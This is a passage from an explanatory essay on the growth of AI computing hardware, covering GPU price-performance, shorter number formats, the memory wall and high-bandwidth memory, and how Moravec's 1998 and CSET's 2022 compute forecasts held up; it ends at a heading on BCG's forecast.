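As the table's last column shows, a designer who quadruples the number of transistors at constant voltage doubles power consumption even without raising the clock speed. After the mid-2000s, designers still got more transistors with each generation, but they could no longer use them to make a single processor much faster. Hennessy and Patterson (2018) report in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that processor performance rose 60% a year in the best period, beginning in the 1980s, and that a single processor core had improved only 3% in the latest year. Performance doubles in a year and a half at the first rate and in 23 years at the second.

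Designers therefore put several cores on each chip and divided the work among them. This saves energy because a slower core can use a lower voltage. If the voltage falls by 20%, each switch uses 36% less energy, and extra cores can make up for the lost speed.

The difficulty is that some work has to happen in order. If a fraction s of a program cannot be divided, then n cores speed it up by a factor of

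1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, if 1% of a program must run in sequence, 64 cores make it about 39 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times faster.

This limit has little effect on neural networks. Most of their computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry in the answer without waiting for the others. GPUs already had many small arithmetic units for graphics, where the colour of each pixel can also be calculated separately. A GPU also fetches one instruction and applies it to many numbers at once, while a CPU core uses much of its circuitry and energy to predict which instruction will come next, and has to discard work when the prediction is wrong.

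After 2007, computing power kept growing mainly for work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. A researcher whose program runs mostly in sequence has gained far less from the chips described below than one who trains neural networks.

### A century of computation per dollar

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plots computing speed per $1,000 for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997, starting with mechanical calculators. Speed per $1,000 rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, which works out to a doubling about every four years in the first period and every two years in the second. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and about a year in the late 1990s.

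The early figures are rough, because mechanical calculators and electronic computers do very different work. But the growth is so large that a tenfold error would change the average doubling time over the eighty years to 1980 only slightly, from 2.7 years to 2.4 or 3.0.

The one-year doubling did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that 16-bit computation per dollar on GPUs doubled every 2.3 years, and lists an almost identical figure for CPUs from AI Impacts' historical data. It also lists "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which has a much shorter doubling time of 1.1 years. Huang's law measures chip speed without considering price, so it is less useful for judging what researchers can afford.

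### AI chips since 2010

Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016, and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022. The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 and about 100 times as much in total. The average doubling time of two and a half years is equivalent to growth of about 32% a year.

Recent progress has been faster. Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and found that it grew 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Almost all of the gain came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Before then, it grew only 6% a year. Because the three-year record depends so heavily on one jump, the long-run rate of 32% is the safer guide to the next decade.

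The average also includes chips that most researchers cannot buy at the listed cost. Google's TPU v6e appears in the data as almost six times as cost-effective as an H100, but Google designed the chip for its own use, and Epoch AI counted what Google paid to have it made. A researcher who rents one also pays Google's margin. Even without being counted at production cost, Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell chip that led sales in late 2025, offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at that time.

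Energy efficiency has improved at about the same pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which fits the 40% in its title. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which means a doubling every two and a half years.

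Because computation per watt and per dollar have risen at about the same rate, the power needed to run a dollar's worth of chips has stayed about the same. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on chips needs about ten times as much electricity to run them.

### Denser transistors, better design and shorter numbers

AI chips got faster because manufacturers fitted in more transistors, designers arranged them to suit neural networks, and programmers learned to use shorter numbers. AI programs traditionally stored each number in 32 bits. A 16-bit number takes half the memory and needs a smaller circuit to multiply, so a chip of the same size can do more multiplications at once. As a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

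The H100 makes it possible to estimate the separate effects, because it can do the same kind of work in several ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared them:

| Arithmetic on the H100 | Speed relative to ordinary 32-bit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 1× |
| Tensor cores, TF32 format (19 bits) | 7× |
| Tensor cores, 16-bit | 15× |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit | 30× |

Tensor cores are circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. Switching from ordinary arithmetic to tensor cores made the H100 seven times faster, although part of that gain came from the shorter TF32 format. Each later step roughly doubled the speed, as the rule predicts. Better design therefore contributed more to the 30-fold gain than shorter numbers did. The H100's gain was unusually large. Across all the AI chips in the study, the average gain from 8-bit tensor arithmetic was about 13-fold.

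The remaining growth, with the number format held fixed, comes from more transistors and other improvements in manufacturing and design. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates it at 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a chip becomes about six times faster in six years. But the H100 cost six times as much as the P100, released six years earlier. If this pair followed the trend, ordinary arithmetic per dollar hardly improved, and nearly all of the H100's 17-fold advantage per dollar came from tensor cores and shorter numbers.

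This is less true of cheaper chips. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, which include consumer graphics cards, ordinary 32-bit computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years.

For the whole field, it is less clear how much each source contributed to the growth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI performance of a chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or about 110-fold in ten years. If Rahman's 36% a year is the growth at a fixed format, it accounts for a factor of about 22, which leaves a factor of five for tensor cores and new formats. But Epoch AI elsewhere put the growth in raw operations at only about 20% a year. That accounts for a factor of six and leaves a factor of 18, which would make tensor cores and new formats the larger contribution.

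AI developers can gain little more processing power by shortening numbers further. They have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and by the rough rule, the three halvings from 32 to 4 bits give about an eightfold gain. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Training with short numbers is harder than inference with them, so developers often train at higher precision to keep the model accurate.

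Chips have kept improving even when gains from using shorter numbers are excluded. Epoch AI's finding of 49% annual growth since 2023 uses a measure that weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's score. On the same measure, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. Future gains will have to come mostly from design and manufacturing, which were still producing large gains from 2023 to 2025.

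### Memory per operation

Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out per second. The earliest had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million of each, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had up to a trillion. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a computer needs to run once through everything in its memory, which was about a second for most machines.

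Moravec's explanation was that customers kept asking whether their next dollar should buy speed or memory. The original Macintosh of 1984 ran half a million instructions a second and had an eighth of a megabyte of memory. It seemed fast but could run only small programs. A later model with the same speed had four megabytes and could run larger programs, but they made it intolerably slow.

The rule was always approximate. These two Macintoshes differed by a factor of 32. The Manchester Baby, with 128 bytes and an instruction every 1.2 milliseconds, had about 0.15 bytes for each instruction per second. But all of these machines were within a factor of ten of Moravec's ratio, whereas today's AI hardware is far from it.

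Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack does 720 million billion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists its stacked memory, or HBM, as 13.4 terabytes, and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second between that memory and the processors. Two ratios follow:

- 13.4 trillion bytes / 720 million billion operations per second = 0.00002 bytes per operation per second
- 720 million billion operations per second / 576 trillion bytes per second = 1,250 operations per byte

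The rack has about 50,000 times less memory for its speed than it would under Moravec's rule. A program must also do about 1,250 operations on every byte it fetches to keep the processors from waiting for data.

The factor of 50,000 exaggerates the change. An instruction on an old computer might fetch a number, compare two numbers or multiply two long ones, and most of these take much more work than multiplying two 4-bit numbers. Ordinary 32-bit operations allow a fairer comparison. The H100 does about 66 trillion of them a second and has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which gives 0.0012 bytes for each operation per second. That is still about 800 times below Moravec's ratio, but counting 32-bit operations instead of 4-bit ones removes most of the difference. The figure for the rack also leaves out the ordinary DRAM attached to its CPUs.

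Moravec also noted that audio and video processors were very fast relative to their memory, because they did simple work on a stream of data. An AI chip is more like these processors than like a Macintosh, so part of the drop in the ratio of memory to speed comes from comparing a specialized machine with general-purpose ones.

Comparing AI chips with earlier AI chips avoids these problems and still shows the gap, which engineers call the memory wall. In Epoch AI's data for 2010 to 2023, speed at a fixed precision doubled every 2.3 years, memory capacity every four years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth only 5.4-fold. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold.

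### Why writing text depends on bandwidth

The memory wall matters most when a program uses each number it fetches only a few times. A language model is a large collection of numbers called weights. To process one token, a chip multiplies each weight it uses by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. If each weight takes four bits, or half a byte, the chip does four operations per byte fetched. The GB200 rack can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so with only one token to process, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

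When a model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together because it already has them, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it thousands of times. When the model writes a reply, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token.

Epoch AI estimates how long each stage takes with a simple rule:

total time = the larger of (time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

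The rule takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum, because a chip can fetch the weights for the next step while it calculates the current one. Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a GB200 rack. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read them. A reply of 1,000 tokens requires reading them 1,000 times, which takes about 870 milliseconds.

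The rack also has to read the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the model refer back to earlier tokens without processing them again. Every user has a separate cache. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens it takes up about 280 megabytes, and reading it adds about half a millisecond per user over the whole reply. With 100 users at once, the times are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data | Total by the rule |
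|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 100 prompts of 8,000 tokens | 100 ms | 1 ms | 100 ms |
| Writing 100 replies of 1,000 tokens | 50 ms at most | 918 ms | 918 ms |

The replies have an eighth as many tokens as the prompts but take nine times as long to generate as the prompts take to read. Doubling the number of arithmetic units would halve the time for reading the prompts but would not speed up the replies. Generating those would take half as long if memory bandwidth doubled. Training is more like reading a prompt, because the text already exists and the chip can process many tokens together.

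Providers reduce the problem by serving many users together, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them. With 800 users, the replies would take about 1,270 milliseconds, so the rack would write eight times as much text in 38% more time. This doesn't remove the limit altogether, because each new user adds another cache to read.

A provider can also use the idle arithmetic units to read other users' prompts while the memory is busy with replies. Epoch AI calculates that arithmetic and data movement balance at about 870 users per rack, beyond which arithmetic sets the limit. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, they balance at only 130 users, because arithmetic grows faster than data movement as prompts get longer. A large company can therefore avoid the bandwidth limit by filling its racks with users, but a researcher who runs a large model on a few conversations at a time cannot.

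Real machines do not reach their listed speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model, it found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes the time the chips spend sending data to each other, so the memory itself achieves more than 30%. Without correcting for this, the two figures raise the rack's ratio from 1,250 operations per byte to about 2,700.

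Shorter numbers also help here because they leave less data to move. With 16-bit weights, the rack would have to read two terabytes for each token, which would take four times as long. This gain will also end once developers cannot shorten the numbers any further.

The price of computation therefore overstates how much more researchers who mostly run models can do per dollar. At the rate in Epoch AI's 2023 data, bandwidth grows less than threefold in six years, while the price of Nvidia's leading chip rose sixfold between the P100 and the H100. A dollar spent on an H100 bought 17 times as much computation as one spent on a P100, but probably less bandwidth.

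### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the industry's main answer to the memory wall. It uses the same kind of DRAM cell as ordinary memory but has a much wider connection to the processor. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips and join them with vertical wires through the silicon. They place the stack beside the processor in the same package, which allows far more connections than a circuit board does.

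The bandwidth of a stack is the number of data connections times the speed of each. An HBM3 stack, the type introduced in 2022, has 1,024 connections that each carry 6.4 billion bits a second:

1,024 × 6.4 billion / 8 = 819 billion bytes per second

A standard DDR5 memory module can run its connections at the same speed as the stack, but it has only 64 of them for data, so it delivers 51 billion bytes a second. The stack delivers sixteen times as much because it has sixteen times as many data connections. Its short wires also save energy. Ma and Patterson estimate that the newest HBM moves about ten times as much data per watt as a DDR5 module.

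Their figures for successive generations show how manufacturers have increased its capacity. All are maximums.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | DRAM chips per stack | Capacity per chip | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 | 1 GB | 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 2 GB | 24 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 2 GB | 24 GB |
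| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 3 GB | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 4 GB | 64 GB |

The capacity of each DRAM chip rose only fourfold in 13 years. The same slowdown in density has made the price of ordinary memory fall more slowly since about 2010. Manufacturers got the other fourfold increase by making the stacks taller. Unlike higher density, this does little to make each bit cheaper, because a taller stack needs more chips and is harder to assemble.

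HBM has therefore become more expensive, while ordinary memory has become cheaper. Ma and Patterson put the rise in HBM's price at 35% between 2023 and 2025, per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, whereas DDR4 bandwidth cost less than half as much in 2025 as in 2022. Their HBM figures come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 value must be a forecast, and the exact increase is uncertain.

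Chipmakers' costs show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounted for about 13%. Some of the rise came from putting more memory on each chip, not from a higher price per gigabyte. For example, an H100 has five stacks of HBM and a Blackwell chip has eight.

That extra memory has let bandwidth catch up a little. Epoch AI put the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes a second in March 2026, growing 4.1-fold a year. It estimates that the chips' total computing power grew more slowly, by 3.4-fold a year. Its 90% confidence interval for bandwidth growth is 4.0 to 4.5, so computing power is unlikely to have grown faster.

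The pattern is similar for individual chips. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers can do about 600 operations for each number it fetches from memory. A GB200 rack working on 4-bit numbers can do 1,250 operations per byte fetched, but each byte holds two numbers, so it does about 625 operations per number, almost the same as the H100. The gap between processing speed and memory bandwidth stopped widening between these two generations because Nvidia raised each chip's bandwidth from 3.3 to 8 terabytes a second by using more and faster memory stacks.

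Capacity for running AI agents, which build up large caches as they work through long tasks, has also grown faster than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid HBM by filling their processors with SRAM, which is faster than DRAM but takes up much more space per bit. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon became too large for SRAM alone, and both companies had to add DRAM. Ma and Patterson first suggest stacking flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. A stack might hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a comparable HBM stack, and deliver data at the same rate. But flash takes far longer to begin each read, and it wears out with repeated writing.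 It could hold a model's weights, which stay the same during inference, but the KV cache, which changes with every token, would still need DRAM.

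## Were earlier forecasts about researchers' compute correct?

In 1998 Hans Moravec forecast that in the 2020s about $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain. A $1,000 graphics card in 2025 had about half the arithmetic speed he called for and less than a thousandth of the memory. Moravec also described a thirty-year period in which computers became far cheaper but AI researchers' programs ran no faster. Later forecasters who expected growth in chips or compute to falter were right about some trends but wrong about what would follow. A 2024 forecast of plentiful compute looked too optimistic by 2026.

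### Moravec's estimate

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer that matches the retina has to run

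1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. For memory, Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which makes 100 million megabytes.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for the game. This supports the estimate only weakly, because nobody had measured that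 fraction.

The step from retina to brain is the most doubtful. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which also includes comments by the economist Robin Hanson, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but by this arithmetic it is too large. His estimate from the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex was 10 billion MIPS. The estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, which is about 27 years of progress if computers double in power every two years.

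Moravec expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once their price fell to about $1,000, below the cost of people. AI programs in 1998 ran on machines of about 500 MIPS, many of which cost more than $1,000. Going from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, it would reach that level in about 2016. Doubling every eighteen months would take until 2024, and doubling every two years until 2033.

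Moravec's earlier forecasts relied on someone paying for a giant machine. According to Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, in 1974 Moravec estimated that the brain performs a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort like the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in ten years for a few billion dollars. No government tried this. By the mid-1980s Moravec had raised the estimate to ten trillion operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. The 1998 forecast raised the estimate to 100 trillion and relied only on falling prices.

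### What $1,000 bought in 2025

Nvidia released the RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, in January 2025. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080* gives its speed as 56 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The figures for the larger RTX 5090 come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549*.

| | Moravec's target | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at launch | $1,000 | $999 | $1,999 |
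| Operations per second | 100 trillion | 56 trillion | 105 trillion |
| Memory | 100 terabytes | 16 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |

American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the RTX 5090 cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the forecast for speed was almost exactly right.

But FLOP/s and MIPS measure different things. Moravec took MIPS ratings from benchmark programs that mix arithmetic with fetching data and other steps, so they reflect the speed most programs get. The RTX 5080's 56 trillion FLOP/s is a theoretical peak, which assumes that each of its 10,752 arithmetic units does a multiplication and an addition on every cycle, at the maximum 2.62 billion cycles a second. Counting each pair as one instruction halves the speed to 28 million MIPS. General-purpose processors fall much further short. AMD's 64-core Threadripper 3990X,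 a high-end desktop processor from 2020, runs at about 2.4 million MIPS, a fortieth of the target.

The forecast therefore came close only for work that suits a graphics card. That includes edge detection, Moravec's starting point, because a chip can look for edges in a million patches of an image at the same time. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who also commented on the essay, had suggested that the cheap machine might combine an ordinary computer with special-purpose chips, as Deep Blue did. Moravec agreed that such chips sometimes helped, and mentioned graphics hardware. He thought the advantage might be fleeting, but it has lasted for neural networks.

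Moravec's memory forecast was badly wrong because he expected memory to keep growing in step with speed. The target of 100 terabytes is more than 6,000 times the memory of an RTX 5080. At the 2026 price of $379 for 32 gigabytes, that much working memory would cost about $1.2 million.

The price of the Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 rose after its launch at $999. It was $1,666 in August 2026 and had reached $2,000 by the end of October, during that year's chip and memory shortage, according to Stockton (2026), *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. At that price, a thousand dollars bought half as much computation as it had at launch.

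### Did human-level AI follow from the hardware?

Moravec also claimed that AI improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware, so human-level AI would arrive at about the same time as computers as powerful as the brain. The claim could be false even if the hardware forecast were exactly right, since a computer can be fast enough without anyone knowing how to program it.

The leading AI systems of 2026 do not run on $1,000 machines. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the open model described earlier, take up 500 gigabytes, so more than thirty RTX 5080s would be needed just to hold them. Moravec foresaw that developers would train programs on large computers and then copy the results to small ones, but he guessed that the large computers might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer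 in March 2025, cost $7 billion, or seven million times Moravec's $1,000.

Moravec had not expected anyone to spend so much. Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would put $20 million into a machine that could come close to human intelligence. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off. Waiting seemed better, because computers improved exponentially while extra money bought only a linear increase in computing power.

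Since then, spending has also grown exponentially. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts growth in the compute used to train flagship models at about fourfold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown only 1.35-fold a year. The remaining growth, about threefold a year, came mostly from companies buying more chips. Moravec had allowed for something like this, but expected it to come from a mass market for household robots.

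### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's account of 1960 to 1990 describes the clearest historical case of hardware growth failing to reach researchers. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, less than Moravec thought it would take to match an insect.

| Period | Typical machine in AI laboratories | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
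| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good part of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

A machine's speed is its price multiplied by the speed each dollar buys. Between the VAX and the personal computer, speed per dollar rose a hundredfold and the price of the machine fell a hundredfold, so a program running on one machine ran no faster. A laboratory with a million dollars could have bought one PDP-10 in the 1970s or a hundred Sun-3s in the mid-1980s. The Sun-3s would have given it a hundred times as much total computing power, but each one would have been no faster than the PDP-10.

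Researchers' access to computing power depended mainly on money. In the 1950s and 1960s the few AI centres had large computers, funded partly out of fear of the Soviet Union. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories kept their ageing PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups shared it. Fields with rich sponsors were exceptions. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity, and oil companies and intelligence agencies paid for their own machines.

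The freeze ended when machines could hardly get any cheaper and their cost levelled off. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later caption to Moravec's chart, dates this change to 1990. After that, individual programs got all of the gain in speed per dollar, and had 30 MIPS by 1994, 500 by 1998 and 1,000 by 2000.

Researchers gained somewhat more than the plateau suggests. Many people shared each PDP-10, so a user at a busy time got only a fraction of 1 MIPS, while the owner of a Sun-3 had the full 1 MIPS at any hour. The speeds and prices also come from one roboticist's account of laboratories like his own. Even so, a fixed amount of compute became more than a thousand times cheaper, yet researchers who wanted to run a larger program still could not.

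### McCarthy's view

Many AI researchers of the time did not think they needed more computing power. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, argued that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI but that the field lacked the necessary theory. Moravec recalls him joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy held much the same opinion in 2007, when he wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to do what people do, its designers have not understood the task.

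This is hard to refute, because there might be an efficient program that nobody has found. But the methods that later succeeded would have been useless at 1 MIPS. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) reports that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took as much computation as a machine can do in 3,640 days at a thousand trillion operations a second. At a million operations a second, it would have taken about ten billion years. McCarthy also blamed the weakness of Go programs on a missing idea. The first Go program to beat a human champion did contain new ideas, but Lohn and Musser list it among the breakthroughs that took record amounts of compute.

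If laboratories agreed with McCarthy that they had enough computing power, they would not have asked for more, so the plateau may partly reflect low demand rather than unmet need. Moravec considered low demand a minor cause and lack of money the major one.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the best computer any AI researcher has. If the median matters, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Typical workstations are the wrong evidence if progress depends on the best computer. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

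In 1992 Moravec tried a computer with 4,096 processors for a program that built maps for a robot. Passing data between the processors took so long that the program never got more than about 40 MIPS, as much as two of the workstations then on researchers' desks. Other users had the same trouble, and computers like it stood mostly unused in AI laboratories. Nearly all conventional supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Outside a few fields such as chess, the best-equipped AI researchers did not have much more usable computing power than the rest.

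Moravec agreed that concentrating equipment would help. He said that giving all of it to 1% of AI laboratories would multiply their computing power by 100, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but that the political fallout might cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that those laboratories would still have ten times as much computing power as before, which by Moravec's reasoning made the plan worthwhile.

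Moravec responded with a simple model. There are 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. The cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI arrives when each researcher's computer reaches 100 million MIPS. If each researcher starts with m times the standard computer, the wait is

log₂(1,000,000 / m) years

which is about 20 years when m = 1. In the other cases, fewer researchers share the same computer budget. The last column multiplies the number of researchers by the years they work.

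| Researchers | Power of each computer | Success in year | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 | 140 |

Spending the dismissed researchers' salaries on computers as well would bring these dates forward by about a year at most.

Ten researchers would have to discover in 140 researcher-years what the full thousand discover in 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could, because research depends on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Yet nothing in the calculation penalizes a small team. Hanson's objection was that it lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers with given computers can complete. In one simple version, with R researchers who each have M MIPS,

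rate of success = R^a × M^b

If total computing power C is fixed, then M = C/R and the rate becomes C^b × R^(a−b). If a is larger than b, many researchers with small machines do better than a few with large machines, and the reverse is true if b is larger. Neither Hanson nor Moravec had measured a or b, so the model can't be used to judge whether the laboratories of the 1980s were wrong to buy many small machines. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

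Hanson also doubted that a lack of compute was holding back most of AI. Moravec's examples of progress that tracked hardware were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided those fields because the available computing power seemed inadequate, and had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew. If those researchers were right, Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge, but never explained how faster computers would supply the knowledge.

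Language models later supplied much of it. GPT-3 learned to write passable program code and simple music from text, though nobody had designed it to. Compute turned out to be a way of acquiring knowledge, but only once there was enough digital text to learn from, so Hanson was right that hardware alone would not have been enough. Researchers still report other constraints. CSET's *How important is compute to the future of AI?* draws on a survey of more than 400 of them to argue that compute is not the all-purpose constraint. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.)

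### Warnings that chips would stop improving

Moravec's forecast required chips to keep improving for three decades, and engineers had often warned that they would not. In the mid-1970s the smallest features on a chip were about three micrometres across, not much more than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Engineers wrote that chips would soon overheat, wires would interfere with each other, and random variation in a few impurity atoms would ruin the transistors. Manufacturers solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages and better insulation. Moravec notes that research laboratories had developed many of the solutions years before manufacturers used them.

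In 1996 a new round of articles suggested that progress might end in about a decade because of heat, electrons leaking out of ever-smaller transistors, and factories that would cost a billion dollars. Moravec dismissed these warnings too, but they were partly right. Clock speeds stopped rising in 2007, largely because of leakage and heat. But the number of transistors per chip kept growing, and companies kept building factories despite the rising cost. A new chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and $20 billion in 2023, according to *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024).

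Moravec made the opposite mistake about later progress. He expected chips to start using components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons, which he thought might speed up progress. Chipmakers instead kept using conventional transistors, and improvement in price-performance slowed to a doubling every two years or more.

### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

By the 2010s the fear was that demand would outrun even a steadily improving supply. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute behind the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel soon argued that such growth was unsustainable, as the forum post *On AI and Compute* recounts. Lohn and Musser, writing for CSET in January 2022, worked out when it would have to stop. At Google's cloud prices, the cost of the largest training run on this trend would pass these landmarks:

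| Cost of one training run | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| $450 million | End of 2021 |
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire output of the US economy | June 2026 |

Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The number of chips set a similar limit, since by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also thought it would become hard to coordinate so many chips on one model. They predicted that the trend would break within two or three years, and "certainly well before 2026", if it had not already broken.

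The old trend did break, as predicted. The *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in compute at fourfold a year, or a doubling every six months. Over four years that multiplies compute by 256, whereas the old trend would have multiplied it by almost 18,000. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also found that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly. The prediction was fairly safe, however, because no cost can grow elevenfold a year for long.

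Lohn and Musser predicted less accurately what developers would do next. They expected developers to shift partly from adding compute to improving algorithms and building models for particular uses. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept quadrupling their compute every year. Lohn and Musser also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as the search for the Higgs boson had cost. This prediction may still hold for a single training run, since a company can use the same machine for many models, but the hardware in Colossus alone cost more than half that amount.

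Earlier forecasters were right to warn that compute might become more expensive. Cloud prices for GPUs had barely changed since 2017, and in 2021 excess demand was already pushing the prices of some GPUs to two or three times retail.

### BCG's forecast of plenty

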